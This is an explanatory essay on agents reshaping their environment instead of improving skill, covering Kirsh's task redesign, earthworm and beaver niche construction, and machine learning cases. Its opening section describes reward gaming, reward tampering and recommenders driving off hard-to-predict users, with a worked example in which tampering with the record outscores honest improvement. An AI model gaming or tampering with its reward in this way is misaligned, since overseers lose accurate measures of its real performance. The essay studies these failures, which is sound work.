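# When Learning Agents Reshape Their Environment Instead of Improving Their Skill

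## Two ways to do better: improve the skill or change the task

Anyone can do better at a task by becoming more skilled or by changing the surroundings so that their existing skill produces better results. A person counting a heap of mixed coins, for example, can practise until mistakes become rare or can move the coins around while counting. Kirsh (1996), in *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself*, describes people counting 30 nickels, dimes and quarters, who got the total wrong more than half the time when they could neither touch the coins nor point at them. Pointing cut the error rate to about 35%. Moving the coins freely cut it to about 20%, without making anyone better at addition.

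Animals and computer programs face the same choice. A program that predicts which articles people will click on can learn to predict better, or it can change its audience until the people who remain are easy to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) draw this contrast in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call the second route a form of cheating in cases such as news recommendation, because the program has changed the task instead of solving it as its designers intended. Few people would call it cheating in the case of the coins. We therefore need to explain when a process that could improve its skill will change the task instead, and why some of these changes are sensible while others amount to fraud.

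### The basic terms

An *optimizer* is any process that changes something in a way that raises a score. Natural selection is an optimizer whose score is *fitness*, roughly an organism's success in leaving offspring. Other optimizers include a person practising the piano and a learning algorithm, the procedure that adjusts a computer program during training. An *agent* is whatever acts, such as the animal, the pianist or the trained program. Its *environment* is everything outside it that it acts on or responds to. Sometimes the optimizer and the agent are the same, as with the pianist, but often they are separate, as when natural selection shapes beavers and the beavers build dams.

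In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions and receives a number, the *reward*, that depends on the results. The learning algorithm then adjusts the program's *policy*, the rule that links each situation to an action, towards whatever earned more reward over the long run. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 surprising episodes from machine learning research, gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

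Problems arise when the reward doesn't match what the designer wants. If the robot's reward depends on how little clutter is visible, the robot may push things under tables and into the wrong cabinets. Earning a high score in a way the designer did not intend is called *reward hacking*.

By convention, researchers treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. They include the calculation of reward, even when it runs on the same computer as the agent. The reward defines the task, so the agent should not be able to rewrite it, though in practice it may be able to.

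### Adapt, move or rebuild

Kirsh, a cognitive scientist, lists three ways for a creature to raise its fitness: it can adapt to its environment, migrate to a new one, or adapt the environment itself. Biologists have arrived at nearly the same list. Krüger, Anaya-Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Individualised niches*, name three processes that fit an individual to its surroundings. In niche conformance the individual adjusts its body or behaviour, in niche choice it picks a place that suits it, and in niche construction it alters the place. Edelaar, Otsuka and Luque (2022), in *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution*, reduce the list to two. Fitness depends on the match between an organism and its environment, so the organism can gain by changing either itself or its environment, and they count both moving and building as ways of changing its environment.

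According to Kirsh, creatures can rebuild their surroundings because no body can be good at everything. A build that makes an animal very fast on flat ground is unlikely to also make it nimble on rocks. If the animal can wear a path through the rocks, the legs it already has become more useful.

He makes this idea more precise in what he calls the *super optimality principle*: a creature that already divides its time perfectly can do better only if the payoff from one of its activities goes up. A lizard, for example, might divide its day between foraging and hiding. If another minute of foraging would bring it more than another minute of hiding, it gains by foraging longer, until the growing danger of being in the open makes the two equally valuable. After that, rearranging the day doesn't help. In symbols, if the lizard spends time *t*ᵢ on task *i* and receives a return *f*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ), its total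 return is highest when the last minute spent on each task brings in the same amount. From there, the total can rise only if one of the functions *f*ᵢ changes. Because the environment sets these payoffs, the creature has to move or rebuild its environment to do better.

Kirsh explicitly assumes that the creature's body and behavioural strategies are fixed, because changing them takes generations. That assumption fails for an animal that learns during its lifetime, or a program that an algorithm adjusts after every few trials, so improving the skill is also an option in those cases. The principle therefore applies where reshaping is the only option, and does not establish that reshaping is better when both are possible. That depends on the effort and resources each requires and how long its benefits last.

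A change that helps with one task can do harm elsewhere. Chimpanzees leave good nutcracking stones where they will need them again, and Kirsh points out that the stones might also draw predators. He counts a redesign as an improvement only if the creature does better across all its tasks combined.

### What an agent can change in a task

To say exactly what a redesign alters, Kirsh borrows a way of describing tasks from Herbert Simon, a founder of research on problem solving. A *task environment* is a graph, in the sense of points joined by arrows. Each point is a state of affairs and each arrow is an action that leads from one state to another. A full description has six parts:

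- the starting state;
- the goal condition, which settles whether the agent has succeeded, or how far;
- the choice points, where the agent must select an action;
- the actions available at each choice point;
- the consequence function, which gives the state that follows from each action;
- a cost metric, which measures each step in time, energy, number of moves or reliability.

Kirsh's example is a bird building a nest. The starting state is a chosen branch plus whatever twigs, feathers and paper lie within, say, 50 metres. The goal condition is a stable structure of a certain shape, size and warmth. When the walls are too low and the bird's beak is empty, the bird is at a choice point, where its possible actions are to fetch one item or another. Once it has an item in its beak, it can place it, drop it or put it aside for later. The consequence function gives the new condition of the nest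 and bird after each action, and the cost might be the energy still needed to finish.

Kirsh describes four ways an agent can redesign a task, which means changing the graph rather than moving along it as actions inside the task do. The first, which he calls Just Say No, removes hard starting states. A beaver that passes over a stream too difficult to dam improves its average result, although it builds no better than before. Routine maintenance keeps awkward states from coming up, as when squirrels store nuts in autumn. Scouting ahead changes what the creature knows about the consequences of its actions. In Kirsh's figures, a lion that attacks a herd straight away can expect a return of 4.5, while one that first finds a better view can expect 5, so the detour is worth taking if it takes less than 0.5 off that return. Tool use adds new actions. New Caledonian crows bite twigs from living trees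 and use them as hooks to reach insects in holes they could not otherwise search.

Arranging coins in piles belongs to a separate family of changes, which leave the graph unchanged and reduce only the mental work. A person can reach the same totals whether the coins are in piles or in a heap.

*Environment reshaping* means any change an agent makes outside itself that raises its score. *Skill improvement* means a change in the agent's body, policy or knowledge that raises its success in an unchanged environment. Kirsh's idea of redesign is broader than environment reshaping because it also includes the beaver that walks past a stream, which does not change the stream, and the lion, which has changed only its own knowledge. Those two cases are closer to skill improvement.

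Kirsh's methods work on starting states, choice points, actions and consequences. None of them touches the goal condition. The beaver still needs a dam that holds water, and the crow still has to get the insect out. Kirsh does not comment on this, but it is what makes his examples look sensible and not fraudulent, and it gives a way to sort reshaping into kinds. Consider a student in a one-hour written exam:

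- If the student clears the desk and lays out the pens, that is *task redesign*, which makes the real goal easier to reach.
- If the student turns back the clock on the wall, that is *constraint change*, which loosens a limit that the task-setter wanted to hold. The extra answers are genuine, but the exam was supposed to show what the student could do in an hour.
- If the student gets hold of the mark book and writes in a higher grade, that is *tampering*. It alters the process that measures success and leaves the goal as far away as before.

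Constraint change and task redesign can alter the same parts of Kirsh's graph, such as which actions are available or how long each one takes. They differ in what the person who set the task intended, which the graph doesn't represent. There are almost no cases of constraint change in wild animals, because nobody sets rules for them. In programs, the two are often hard to tell apart. Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into cases where the reward itself is flawed and cases where the environment allows something the designer assumed it ruled out. They call the boundary between these cases fuzzy, because rewards and constraints together specify the task.

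*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives tampering a firmer definition: inappropriate influence on the process that produces the observed reward. The observed reward is the number that actually reaches the agent, while the intended reward would encourage the task the designer has in mind. In one of the paper's examples, experimenters in the 1950s placed electrodes in a region of rats' brains that produces pleasure, and gave the rats a button that switched the current on. The rats could then get the signal that normally accompanies things they need without getting those things, and they pressed the button and neglected food and sleep.

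Much reward hacking exploits a score that rewards the wrong thing, without tampering with the scoring. Researchers call this reward gaming. Dharna and colleagues recount the case of a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The boat found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from their definition of tampering because it leaves the scoring unchanged. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes the same distinction and lists the places where tampering can happen: the human feedback that trains the reward calculation, the observations that go into it, the code that performs it, and the computer memory that holds the result.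 A better reward calculation can in principle cure gaming, but tampering bypasses or changes the calculation, however good it is.

### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

An optimizer will not necessarily take a shortcut that would improve its performance. Krueger and colleagues distinguish three stages. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the learner's performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. It is *pursued* if the learner performs the behaviour.

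Their example is again a program that recommends content and is scored on how well it predicts clicks. Suppose some kinds of user are easier to predict than others. The program would then score better if the difficult users left, so there is an incentive to drive them away. This incentive stays hidden if the learning algorithm is *myopic*, meaning that it adjusts the program by the immediate result of each recommendation and ignores who turns up later. A second, outer learning process could reveal the incentive by comparing whole versions of the program over longer stretches and copying the ones that did best, since versions that happened to drive off difficult users would be among those copied. The program may still not pursue the incentive, because working out which recommendations drive people away is too hard or because improving the predictions raises the score more.

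This makes good behaviour hard to interpret. A learner may leave a shortcut alone because the incentive is hidden from it, or because it had too little capacity, too little training or bad luck. More training should change nothing in the first case, but could lead the learner to take the shortcut in the others. Changing the learning method can also reveal an existing incentive to the learner, so its behaviour can change even when designers leave the reward as it was.

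### A worked example

These invented numbers illustrate how resource use, persistence and measurement interact. An agent attempts the same task many times. Each success is worth 1, and its success rate is 0.80. It can practise, using resources worth 2 to raise the rate to 0.85, or redesign the task, using resources worth 6 to raise the rate to 0.95.

Over *n* trials, practice yields a net gain of 0.05*n* − 2 and redesign yields 0.15*n* − 6. The difference is 0.10*n* − 4, so redesign is better after 40 trials. At 100 trials, redesign yields 9 and practice yields 3. With these numbers, both options also break even at 40 trials, so an agent that expects fewer does best to do neither.

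If the benefit of the redesign shrinks by 5% with every trial, as when a path grows over or a tidy workshop fills up again, the total benefit cannot exceed 0.15 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 0.15 ÷ 0.05 = 3, however long the agent carries on. The agent gives up 6 to make the redesign, so it never recovers what it put in. The benefit would have to fade by less than 2.5% per trial for the total ever to exceed 6. *Persistence* is how long a change to the environment lasts and remains useful. Kirsh expects a redesigned environment to drift back towards its original state once the creature that maintained it has died, so persistence usually requires continued upkeep by the agent.

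Tampering is the third option. It costs 1 and sets the recorded success rate to 1.00, while the agent goes on succeeding at 0.80.

| Option | Cost | Gain per trial | Net after 10 trials | Net after 40 | Net after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 2 | 0.05 | −1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Redesign that lasts | 6 | 0.15 | −4.5 | 0 | 9 |
| Redesign that fades by 5% per trial | 6 | 0.15 at first | −4.8 | −3.4 | −3.0 |
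| Tampering, by the record | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 7 | 19 |
| Tampering, by real success | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If the optimizer receives only the record, tampering yields a net gain after 5 trials and beats both honest options however many trials there are. It also removes the reason to do anything else. Once the record is at 1.00, practice would still raise real success by 0.05 per trial, but the record can't go any higher, so the only measured effect would be the deduction of 2 for practicing.

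How far ahead the optimizer looks also matters. A learning algorithm that considers only the next 20 trials will reject both practice and redesign, which need 40 to break even, but will still find tampering worthwhile. A short horizon therefore protects only against shortcuts whose benefits come slowly. Sharing a redesign can make it worthwhile even when each agent has few trials. Ten agents with 10 trials each would lose 4.5 apiece if each made its own redesign, but would gain a total of 9 if a single lasting redesign served them all.

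These numbers favor tampering. If tampering took 50 units because the record was well guarded, it would need 250 trials to be worthwhile even as measured by the record, and at 100 trials a lasting redesign would be far ahead.

### Is finding a shortcut a skill?

Someone could object that the contrast between improving a skill and changing the task is artificial, because it takes ability to work out that a twig can be a hook, or that three targets in a lagoon keep coming back. On this view, a program that finds a route to a high score that its designers missed has become more skilled.

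In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the red block over instead. For someone testing a learning algorithm, they write, this is "a good sign", because the algorithm has found a new way to reach the objective it received. They place the flipped block on the same spectrum as Move 37, which astonished human experts when the program AlphaGo played it in 2016 against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. As Dharna and colleagues agree, the same optimization produces both breakthroughs and exploits, so how surprising a solution is doesn't show which kind it is.

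But skill is always relative to a task. Krakovna and colleagues mention a student who copies a classmate's homework. The student may be very good at copying but will still do badly in the next exam. This suggests testing an agent by blocking or undoing its change to the surroundings and then measuring the original goal again. In the worked example, an agent that practised still succeeds at 0.85, while an agent that redesigned or tampered drops back to 0.80. Move 37 passes the test because AlphaGo played it under the ordinary rules and won. The crow can no longer reach the insect without its twig, so its gain depended on changing the environment, even though it still knows how to make the hook. Many real cases are mixed in this way, because the agent learns a skill for changing its surroundings.

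The Lego arm never altered the scoring or the rules, so the test has no changes to undo. The only remaining question is whether the red block is on top of the blue one. Answering it requires knowing what the designer wanted, and Krakovna and colleagues concede that there is no objective way to tell desirable surprises from undesirable ones.

The objection is right on one important point, that ability does not push an optimizer towards the intended solution. A weak learning algorithm may settle on roughly that solution because it cannot find anything cleverer. Krakovna and colleagues expect that a very good one, given a slightly wrong specification, may find an intricate solution that the weak one would miss. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, more capacity can turn a revealed incentive into a pursued one, whether the incentive is to get better at the task or to get round it.

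## Earthworms, which alter the soil instead of their bodies

Earthworms descend from freshwater animals, and after tens or perhaps hundreds of millions of years on land, their bodies still handle water much as a pond animal's body does. *Evolution's Engineers* (Lala and Chiu) notes that a worm dug up on a sunny day seems to shrivel at once. *Niche Construction* (Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman, 2003) attributes the worms' survival to what they do to the soil. Its account follows both Charles Darwin's 1881 book on worms and work that the physiologist J. Scott Turner published in 2000. If this account is right, the worms are an example of task redesign on a very large scale, since they stay moist by changing the soil, with bodies that natural selection has hardly adapted to land.

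### A freshwater animal on land

Fresh water is more dilute than an animal's body fluids, so water keeps seeping in through a freshwater animal's skin while salt leaks out. The animal gets rid of the extra water and holds on to salt by producing a lot of dilute urine. On land the danger is drying out, and most land animals have evolved ways to lose less water. Earthworms, however, kept the older, freshwater type of kidney. Their kidneys, called nephridia, are small tubes that take in body fluid, recover salt from it and pass out the watery remainder.

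Dietz and Alvarado (1970), in *Osmotic and Ionic Regulation in Lumbricus terrestris L*, tested how far the resemblance goes by keeping common earthworms in artificial pond water, where they survived for months. The worms swelled to 115% of their weight in soil in about two days, then held steady. Each day they got rid of water equal to a little under 24% of their body weight. Almost all of this water had entered through the skin, and only about 4% had been swallowed. The worms could also absorb sodium and chloride from very dilute water. Dietz and Alvarado concluded that earthworms balance their water in most respects as other freshwater animals do.

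To estimate urine production, Dietz and Alvarado injected worms with a tracer that they assumed would leave the body in the urine. Of ten worms moved straight from soil to pond water, six cleared the tracer about as fast as worms already used to pond water, but four cleared it at only about a seventh of that rate. Dietz and Alvarado suggest that the kidneys of worms in soil normally work slowly and speed up when the worms get wet. Odling-Smee and colleagues describe earthworms as producing the high volumes of urine typical of freshwater animals. Earthworms do have kidneys of the freshwater type, but they may produce that much urine mainly when they are in water.

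### How worms loosen the soil's hold on water

Water in damp soil clings to the grains and sits in the pores between them, and it is harder to draw out of narrower pores. Soil scientists express how strongly the soil holds water as a suction, called the *matric potential*. A worm can take in water through its skin only while its body fluids attract water more strongly than the soil does, so its uptake depends on how tightly the soil holds water as well as how much water there is.

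An experiment on another common species supports this. *The response of Allolobophora chlorotica to drought stress in four soils* (2025) describes worms in four soils of different textures that were gradually drying. The soil's suction predicted the worms' behaviour better than its water content did. At a suction equal to the pull of a 39-centimetre column of water, every worm stayed active and gained weight. At a suction equal to the pull of a column of about 112 metres, every worm went dormant, except in the sandiest soil. A rough calculation from Dietz and Alvarado's salt measurements suggests that an earthworm's body fluids can pull against a column of roughly 40 metres, which is between those two suctions.

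Worms change this suction in several ways. Their tunnels are wide channels, which hold water only loosely. Worms also swallow soil and excrete it as *casts*, which contain more organic carbon, nitrogen and polysaccharides (sugar chains, many of them sticky) than the original soil. Microbes grow on the casts, and the sticky material helps bind fine grains into crumbs, or *aggregates*. Crumbly soil has wide gaps between its crumbs as well as narrow pores inside them, so some of its water comes away easily.

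The worms' secretions also change the soil. Mucus keeps their skin moist and mixes with packed casts to coat the burrow walls in a layer up to a centimetre thick, which Darwin compared to cement. Glands near the gullet produce calcite, a form of calcium carbonate, and calcium makes clay particles clump together. Worms also drag dead leaves underground, which feeds the worms and the microbes. Odling-Smee and colleagues report that earthworms in temperate grassland can swallow up to 90 tons of soil per hectare in a year.

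Lala and Chiu conclude that these activities weaken the soil's hold on water, so a worm can more easily replace the water it loses. *Multiple routes to adaptation*, a page on a website about niche construction, describes the result as "a simulated aquatic environment on land". But this helps a worm only if enough water remains, and the same activities can also dry the soil. Burrows improve drainage, and Lala and Chiu report that in North American forests, where European earthworms are invaders, the loss of the leaf layer leaves the surface warmer and drier.

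Worm bodies did change to some extent. Odling-Smee and colleagues think the worms' skin structure and amount of mucus probably evolved together with the soil they worked. Worms also adjust their bodies by going dormant in a drought, when working the soil no longer helps.

### Niche construction and ecological inheritance

Biologists call what the worms do *niche construction*, in which organisms modify their own or each other's selective environment (the conditions that determine which variants leave more offspring). A reference site at the University of St Andrews classifies it in two ways. Niche construction is *perturbational* if organisms physically change their surroundings and *relocational* if they move to different ones. Either kind can be *inceptive*, if it introduces a new change in selection, or *counteractive*, if it wholly or partly cancels an earlier change. Earthworms and their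 ancestors provide examples of all four combinations.

| | Inceptive | Counteractive |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbational | European worms strip the leaf layer from forests that had no worms | Worms loosen the soil's hold on water, which offsets the move to land |
| Relocational | The worms' ancestors leave fresh water for land | A worm goes deeper to find damp soil in a dry spell |

Only the perturbational kind reshapes the environment. A worm that moves deeper is migrating, in Kirsh's terms, and doesn't make the soil it left any wetter.

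Niche construction doesn't have to be an adaptation, or even help the organism responsible. Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016), in *An introduction to niche construction theory*, mention desert snails that eat lichens growing inside rocks and turn rock into soil as a by-product. Because every organism changes its surroundings a little, they recommend three tests. The first two, which establish niche construction, are that the organism significantly modifies the environment and that the modification influences selection on a recipient, either the same species or another. The third is that a recipient population has evolved in response, and only if this is also met has niche construction been shown to affect evolution.

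A change to the environment can influence selection only if it lasts, and Odling-Smee and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. A spider's web may not survive the day, but every generation of spiders builds new ones, so webs are nearly always present to influence selection. Soil worked by earthworms stays changed without being rebuilt. When organisms receive an environment modified by earlier ones, along with the selection pressures that come with it, biologists call this *ecological inheritance*.

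Odling-Smee and colleagues liken inheriting altered soil to inheriting property. Unlike genes, which must be copied and pass only once, from parent to offspring, soil just has to stay as it is, and it can pass to any worm living there, related or not, at any age. According to Lala and Chiu, earthworms probably don't dig burrows wider than their own bodies, yet small worms often turn up in wide burrows, so they must have moved into ones that bigger worms had dug. Researchers doing long-term fieldwork have also found worms using the same burrows for much longer than a worm lives.

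### Lewontin's equations

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin put the underlying idea into two pairs of equations in 1983. Let *O* stand for the state of the organisms in a population and *E* for the state of their environment. The first pair represents what he took to be the conventional picture:

d*O*/d*t* = *f*(*O*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *g*(*E*)

The left-hand sides are rates of change over time. The organisms' rate of change depends on their current state and their environment, while the environment's depends only on its own current state. Someone who knew the function *g* could work out the whole history of the soil without knowing whether it contained worms, and then use that history to work out how the worms evolved.

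Lewontin thought that a second pair was closer to what happens in nature:

d*O*/d*t* = *f*(*O*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *g*(*O*, *E*)

The only difference is the *O* in the last line, but now neither equation can be solved without the other. Worms alter the soil, the altered soil changes which worms do well, and those worms alter the soil in turn.

Lewontin's equations are only schematic. Since *f* and *g* could be almost any functions, the equations don't show how fast the feedback works or whether it produces outcomes that ordinary selection would not.

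### Two genes and a slow resource

Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman made the scheme specific in *The evolutionary consequences of niche construction* (1996) with a model of two genes. The first gene affects how much its carriers alter a resource in the environment, and the amount of that resource determines which version of the second gene does better. They added a more realistic resource in 1999. Their 2001 paper, *Cultural niche construction and human evolution*, repeats both versions but replaces the first gene with a learned habit. The resource works the same way.

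For earthworms, the resource *R* could be how loosely the soil holds water, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first gene has a "builder" version with frequency *p* in the population. The second gene might affect skin or mucus, with version *A* suited to loosened soil and version *a* to unworked soil. In the 1996 model, *R* in any generation is the average of *p* over the last *n* generations. A worm with two copies of *A* gains fitness in proportion to *R*, a worm with two copies of *a* gains in proportion to 1 − *R*, and a worm with one of each falls between them. If nothing else affects the second gene, selection favours *A* whenever *R* is above one half.

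Suppose that *n* is 10. The builder version is absent at first, and its frequency rises by 0.1 per generation until every worm has it in generation 10. It then declines at the same rate because conditions have become unfavorable to it. These numbers are invented, but the resource is calculated from them using the 1996 rule.

| Generation | Builder frequency *p* | Resource *R* | Version favoured |
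|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | *a* |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | *a* |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | *a* |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.55 | *A* |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.75 | *A* |
| 19 | 0.1 | 0.55 | *A* |
| 20 | 0 | 0.45 | *a* |

The builder version reaches one half in generation 5, but the resource doesn't pass one half until generation 10, because the average still includes generations with few or no builders. Builders start to decline after generation 10, but because of the same lag, the soil keeps improving for another four generations. *A* is still gaining in generation 19, when only one in ten copies of the first gene is the builder version.

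Laland and colleagues call this second effect *evolutionary momentum*: a population keeps evolving in one direction after the selection that started it has stopped or reversed. They also found *evolutionary inertia*, in which a population that has settled into a stable state needs more time, or unusually strong selection, to leave it (Laland and Sterelny, 2006, *Seven Reasons (Not) to Neglect Niche Construction*).

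The 1999 version replaces the plain average with a resource that also wears away and renews itself. When the organisms add to the resource, the rule is

*R*ₜ = λ₁*R*ₜ₋₁ + λ₂*p*ₜ + λ₃

where λ₁ is the share of the old resource that survives into the next generation, λ₂ measures what the builders add, and λ₃ is the renewal that happens without them. A further term covers organisms that use the resource up. *Niche Construction on Environmental Gradients* applies this rule separately to each cell of a 200-by-200 grid, so that conditions can differ from place to place.

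Under this rule, the builders' effect lasts longer after they stop if the soil retains more of its structure from one generation to the next. Suppose the soil loses a tenth of its structure each generation, with λ₁ = 0.9, λ₂ = 0.08 and λ₃ = 0.02. *R* settles at 1 with builders everywhere and at 0.2 without them. If building stops suddenly after a long period, *R* stays above one half for nine more generations. If the soil instead loses half its structure each generation, with λ₁ = 0.5, λ₂ = 0.4 and λ₃ = 0.1, *R* settles at the same two levels but stays above one half for only one generation after building stops.

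Niche construction can also spread a variant that would otherwise be harmful. Suppose *A* lowers its carriers' fitness by 0.05 in any soil, perhaps because extra mucus takes energy to make, and that the resource can add up to 0.2. Worms with two copies of *A* then do better than worms with two copies of *a* when 0.2*R* − 0.05 is greater than 0.2(1 − *R*), which means when *R* is above 0.625. Selection removes *A* in unworked soil, where *R* is 0.2, but in soil that generations of builders have improved, *A* can replace *a* completely despite its fixed disadvantage. In the 1996 model, niche construction can also keep two versions of a gene together where standard theory predicts that one will win, or remove one of two versions that would otherwise coexist.

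These models show that such effects are possible and roughly what they require, but not that any of this happened to earthworms. Laland and Sterelny use earthworms only as an illustration, and neither gene in the example affects the kidneys.

### Why the soil and not the kidneys?

In the worked example with practice and redesign, the better choice depended on the effort required, how many attempts would benefit, and how quickly the benefit faded. For earthworms, all three seem to favour working the soil. Digging takes a lot of energy, but a worm has to move through soil anyway to eat and hide, so it gets much of the improvement to its water supply as a by-product. The improved soil lasts for generations, and a worm that inherits a burrow can benefit from it by doing little more than maintaining it.

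Who benefits also matters. A worm lives inside the soil it alters and doesn't go far, so it is among the first to gain from its own work. If the benefit spread evenly over a whole population, worms that did no building would gain just as much without doing the work. The resource in the two-gene models is shared in this way, yet a builder variant still takes over in work by Silver and Di Paolo (2005), which Laland and Sterelny cite. The builder variant creates conditions that favour a particular version of another gene, and because offspring tend to inherit the two together, both spread.

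Once worms had made the soil wet enough, they would also have gained less from a kidney that saved water. Laland and Sterelny describe a similar case in aphids, which make their host plants put more of the amino acid cysteine into the sap. *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids, has a gene for making cysteine that seems to have broken down through mutation, apparently because the plant's supply removed the selection that kept the gene working. In earthworms, the same process would have stopped a new ability from evolving, which is harder to detect because it leaves no broken gene behind.

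This applies only in moderately damp places. Very dry ground has little water for a worm to loosen from the soil, so a worm there would do better with a land animal's kidneys and skin.

Biologists have measured the freshwater physiology of living earthworms, their effects on soil and their reuse of burrows, but the claim that earthworms altered the soil instead of their bodies as they evolved is an inference from these facts. Earthworms clearly pass the first of Laland, Matthews and Feldman's three tests and very probably pass the second. For the third, Odling-Smee and colleagues say only that it is "likely" that skin and mucus evolved in response to worked soil. Laland, Matthews and Feldman concede that for many standard examples of niche construction, nobody has yet shown that the activity fed back into evolution. Biologists also dispute whether niche construction is an evolutionary process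 in its own right.

Flooding offers a simpler explanation for the kidneys. Earthworms live in moist soil, and Dietz and Alvarado note that rainy seasons put them under water. A regularly flooded animal needs to shed water quickly, so kidneys that speed up in water and slow down in soil would suit it well. Selection may have kept the freshwater kidney because it was useful, whether or not the worms had improved the soil. The two explanations are compatible, but niche construction has a much smaller role in this one.

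The North American invasion also limits how much ecological inheritance can explain. Lala and Chiu report that the native worms had almost died out in the last ice ages, and many forests had none until settlers brought European worms in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. The first worms in these forests survived in soil that no worm had worked for thousands of years, and invading worms typically transform a forest's soil within about ten years. So worms don't need soil that their ancestors improved, although they may do better in it.

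Researchers should be able to measure how much worked soil helps earthworms stay hydrated by keeping some worms in worked soil and others in unworked soil with the same water content. They could also compare the kidneys of species that maintain permanent burrows with those of species that don't, choosing from more than 6,000 earthworm species.

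## Beaver dams and the dispute over niche construction as an evolutionary force

A beaver dam turns a stretch of stream into a pond, and the pond changes how nutrients circulate in the surrounding valley, how fast dead plants decay and which other species can live there. Biologists agree that beavers have these effects but disagree about how to explain them. Some treat the dam as a part of the beaver outside its body, shaped by natural selection just as its teeth were. Others treat building as a force in evolution alongside natural selection. The dispute is partly about what "evolutionary process" means and partly about whether selection works differently in surroundings that organisms have made for themselves. Biologists have begun to investigate the second question with measurements.

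### One dam, two explanations

An organism's *phenotype* is its observable features, such as its anatomy and behaviour. In 1982 Richard Dawkins argued that genes also have effects beyond the body, which he called the *extended phenotype*. Edelaar and colleagues list three kinds of effect he had in mind: structures that animals make, changes that parasites cause in their hosts' behaviour, and changes that signals cause in the behaviour of the animals that receive them. On this view, some beavers carry alleles (versions of a gene) that lead them to build better dams. Those beavers leave more offspring, so the alleles spread, just as alleles for better teeth would.

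Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman don't deny this, but they think it leaves out most of a dam's effects. The pond alters selection on nearly every feature of the beavers living in it, including features unrelated to building. It might, for instance, favour beavers that resist a parasite found in still water. Beaver families maintain their dams and lodges for generations, so these pressures can outlast any one beaver, a case of ecological inheritance. In their 2003 book, they called niche construction "a second major participant in evolution", after natural selection.

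The two accounts differ most over by-products. Fogarty and Wade (2022), in *Niche construction in quantitative traits*, report that Dawkins wanted to keep the term "niche construction" for changes that organisms actively engineer, and to call the passive by-products of their way of life "niche changing". He reasoned that selection needs a link between genes and results. A good dam mostly helps the family that built it, so alleles for good building go together with success. If mud from the pond enriches the whole valley, good and bad builders benefit alike, so selection can't favour building because of the mud. But the mud may still affect which beavers do well for other reasons, and Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman want to study effects of that kind.

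### A process, or the cause of one?

*The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014) sets out the dispute from both sides, since Laland, a proponent of niche construction, wrote it with four sceptics. The sceptics define evolution as a change in how common different genes are, and they recognise four processes that can cause it. Mutation and migration supply variation, while natural selection and drift (random change) sort it. Building a dam neither supplies variation nor sorts it. It can cause selection, as a change in the climate can, but the sceptics consider it a category error to list a cause of selection alongside selection itself.

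Laland uses "evolutionary process" for anything that systematically biases the direction or rate of evolution, which would include building. He also rejects the comparison with climate. Genes and learning guide what organisms do to their surroundings, so the changes aren't random. The amount of change also depends on how many organisms are building, so the surroundings and the population change together, with the time lags that appear in the two-gene models. This feedback is missing when a drought selects for birds with different beaks, because the beaks don't affect the drought.

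Their main test case is milk. Adults who can digest lactose, the sugar in milk, are more common in populations with a history of dairy farming. The sceptics say that farming changed people's diet and selection then favoured those who could digest milk. Laland objects that earlier selection can't explain the farming, because there are no genes for keeping cows. He adds that biologists using the standard account long believed that the ability to digest milk spread before dairy farming, until researchers sympathetic to niche construction helped show the reverse. The sceptics reply that standard theory also explains the corrected order, and they want a prediction that it could not make even in principle. Laland concedes that niche construction offers no such prediction, but says the same is true of other useful theories, such as kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives.

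Gupta, Prasad and colleagues made the case more harshly in 2017, arguing that the charge that standard theory has avoided the ways organisms shape selection "does not really stand in the face of the evidence". Feldman, Odling-Smee and Laland replied in *Why Gupta et al.'s critique of niche construction theory is off target* that their critics were attacking claims that are not part of niche construction theory. They said biologists had recognized niche construction as a phenomenon but neglected it as a cause of evolution. Gupta and colleagues responded that they had drawn this distinction themselves and that several of their specific questions were still unanswered.

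The critics have the stronger historical argument. Darwin wrote about how worms and corals change their surroundings, and theories of social behaviour, sexual selection and coevolution all deal with organisms that alter selection on themselves or others. It is easier to defend Laland's narrower claim that biologists had studied these effects piecemeal and paid too little attention to those that pass through physical resources. Even the critics allow that the beaver dam may be a good example of a topic that niche construction theory drew attention to.

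### Does building push evolution in a particular direction?

Natural selection produces adaptation because it keeps what raises fitness and discards what lowers it. The sceptics argue that niche construction doesn't select in this way and can also do harm, as when parasites competing for the resources of the same host kill it sooner. Laland replies that building must usually help the builder, at least in the short term, because an animal that changed its surroundings at random would not survive for long. He adds that selection or learning would remove a habit that did harm on average. He accepts that effects can accumulate, so a change that is useful now may do damage several generations later.

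But in this reply, selection is one of the filters. *Evolutionary significance of niche construction*, a page on a website about the theory, accepts that niche construction is orderly largely because it evolved through earlier natural selection, but maintains that organisms are still active causes because genes influence what they do without fully determining it. How much this adds depends on the animal. If a beaver built the same dam everywhere by instinct, past selection would explain nearly all of the direction in its building. The more an animal learns or adjusts its work to the site, the more of that direction is explained by what happens in its own lifetime.

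### How wide should the term be?

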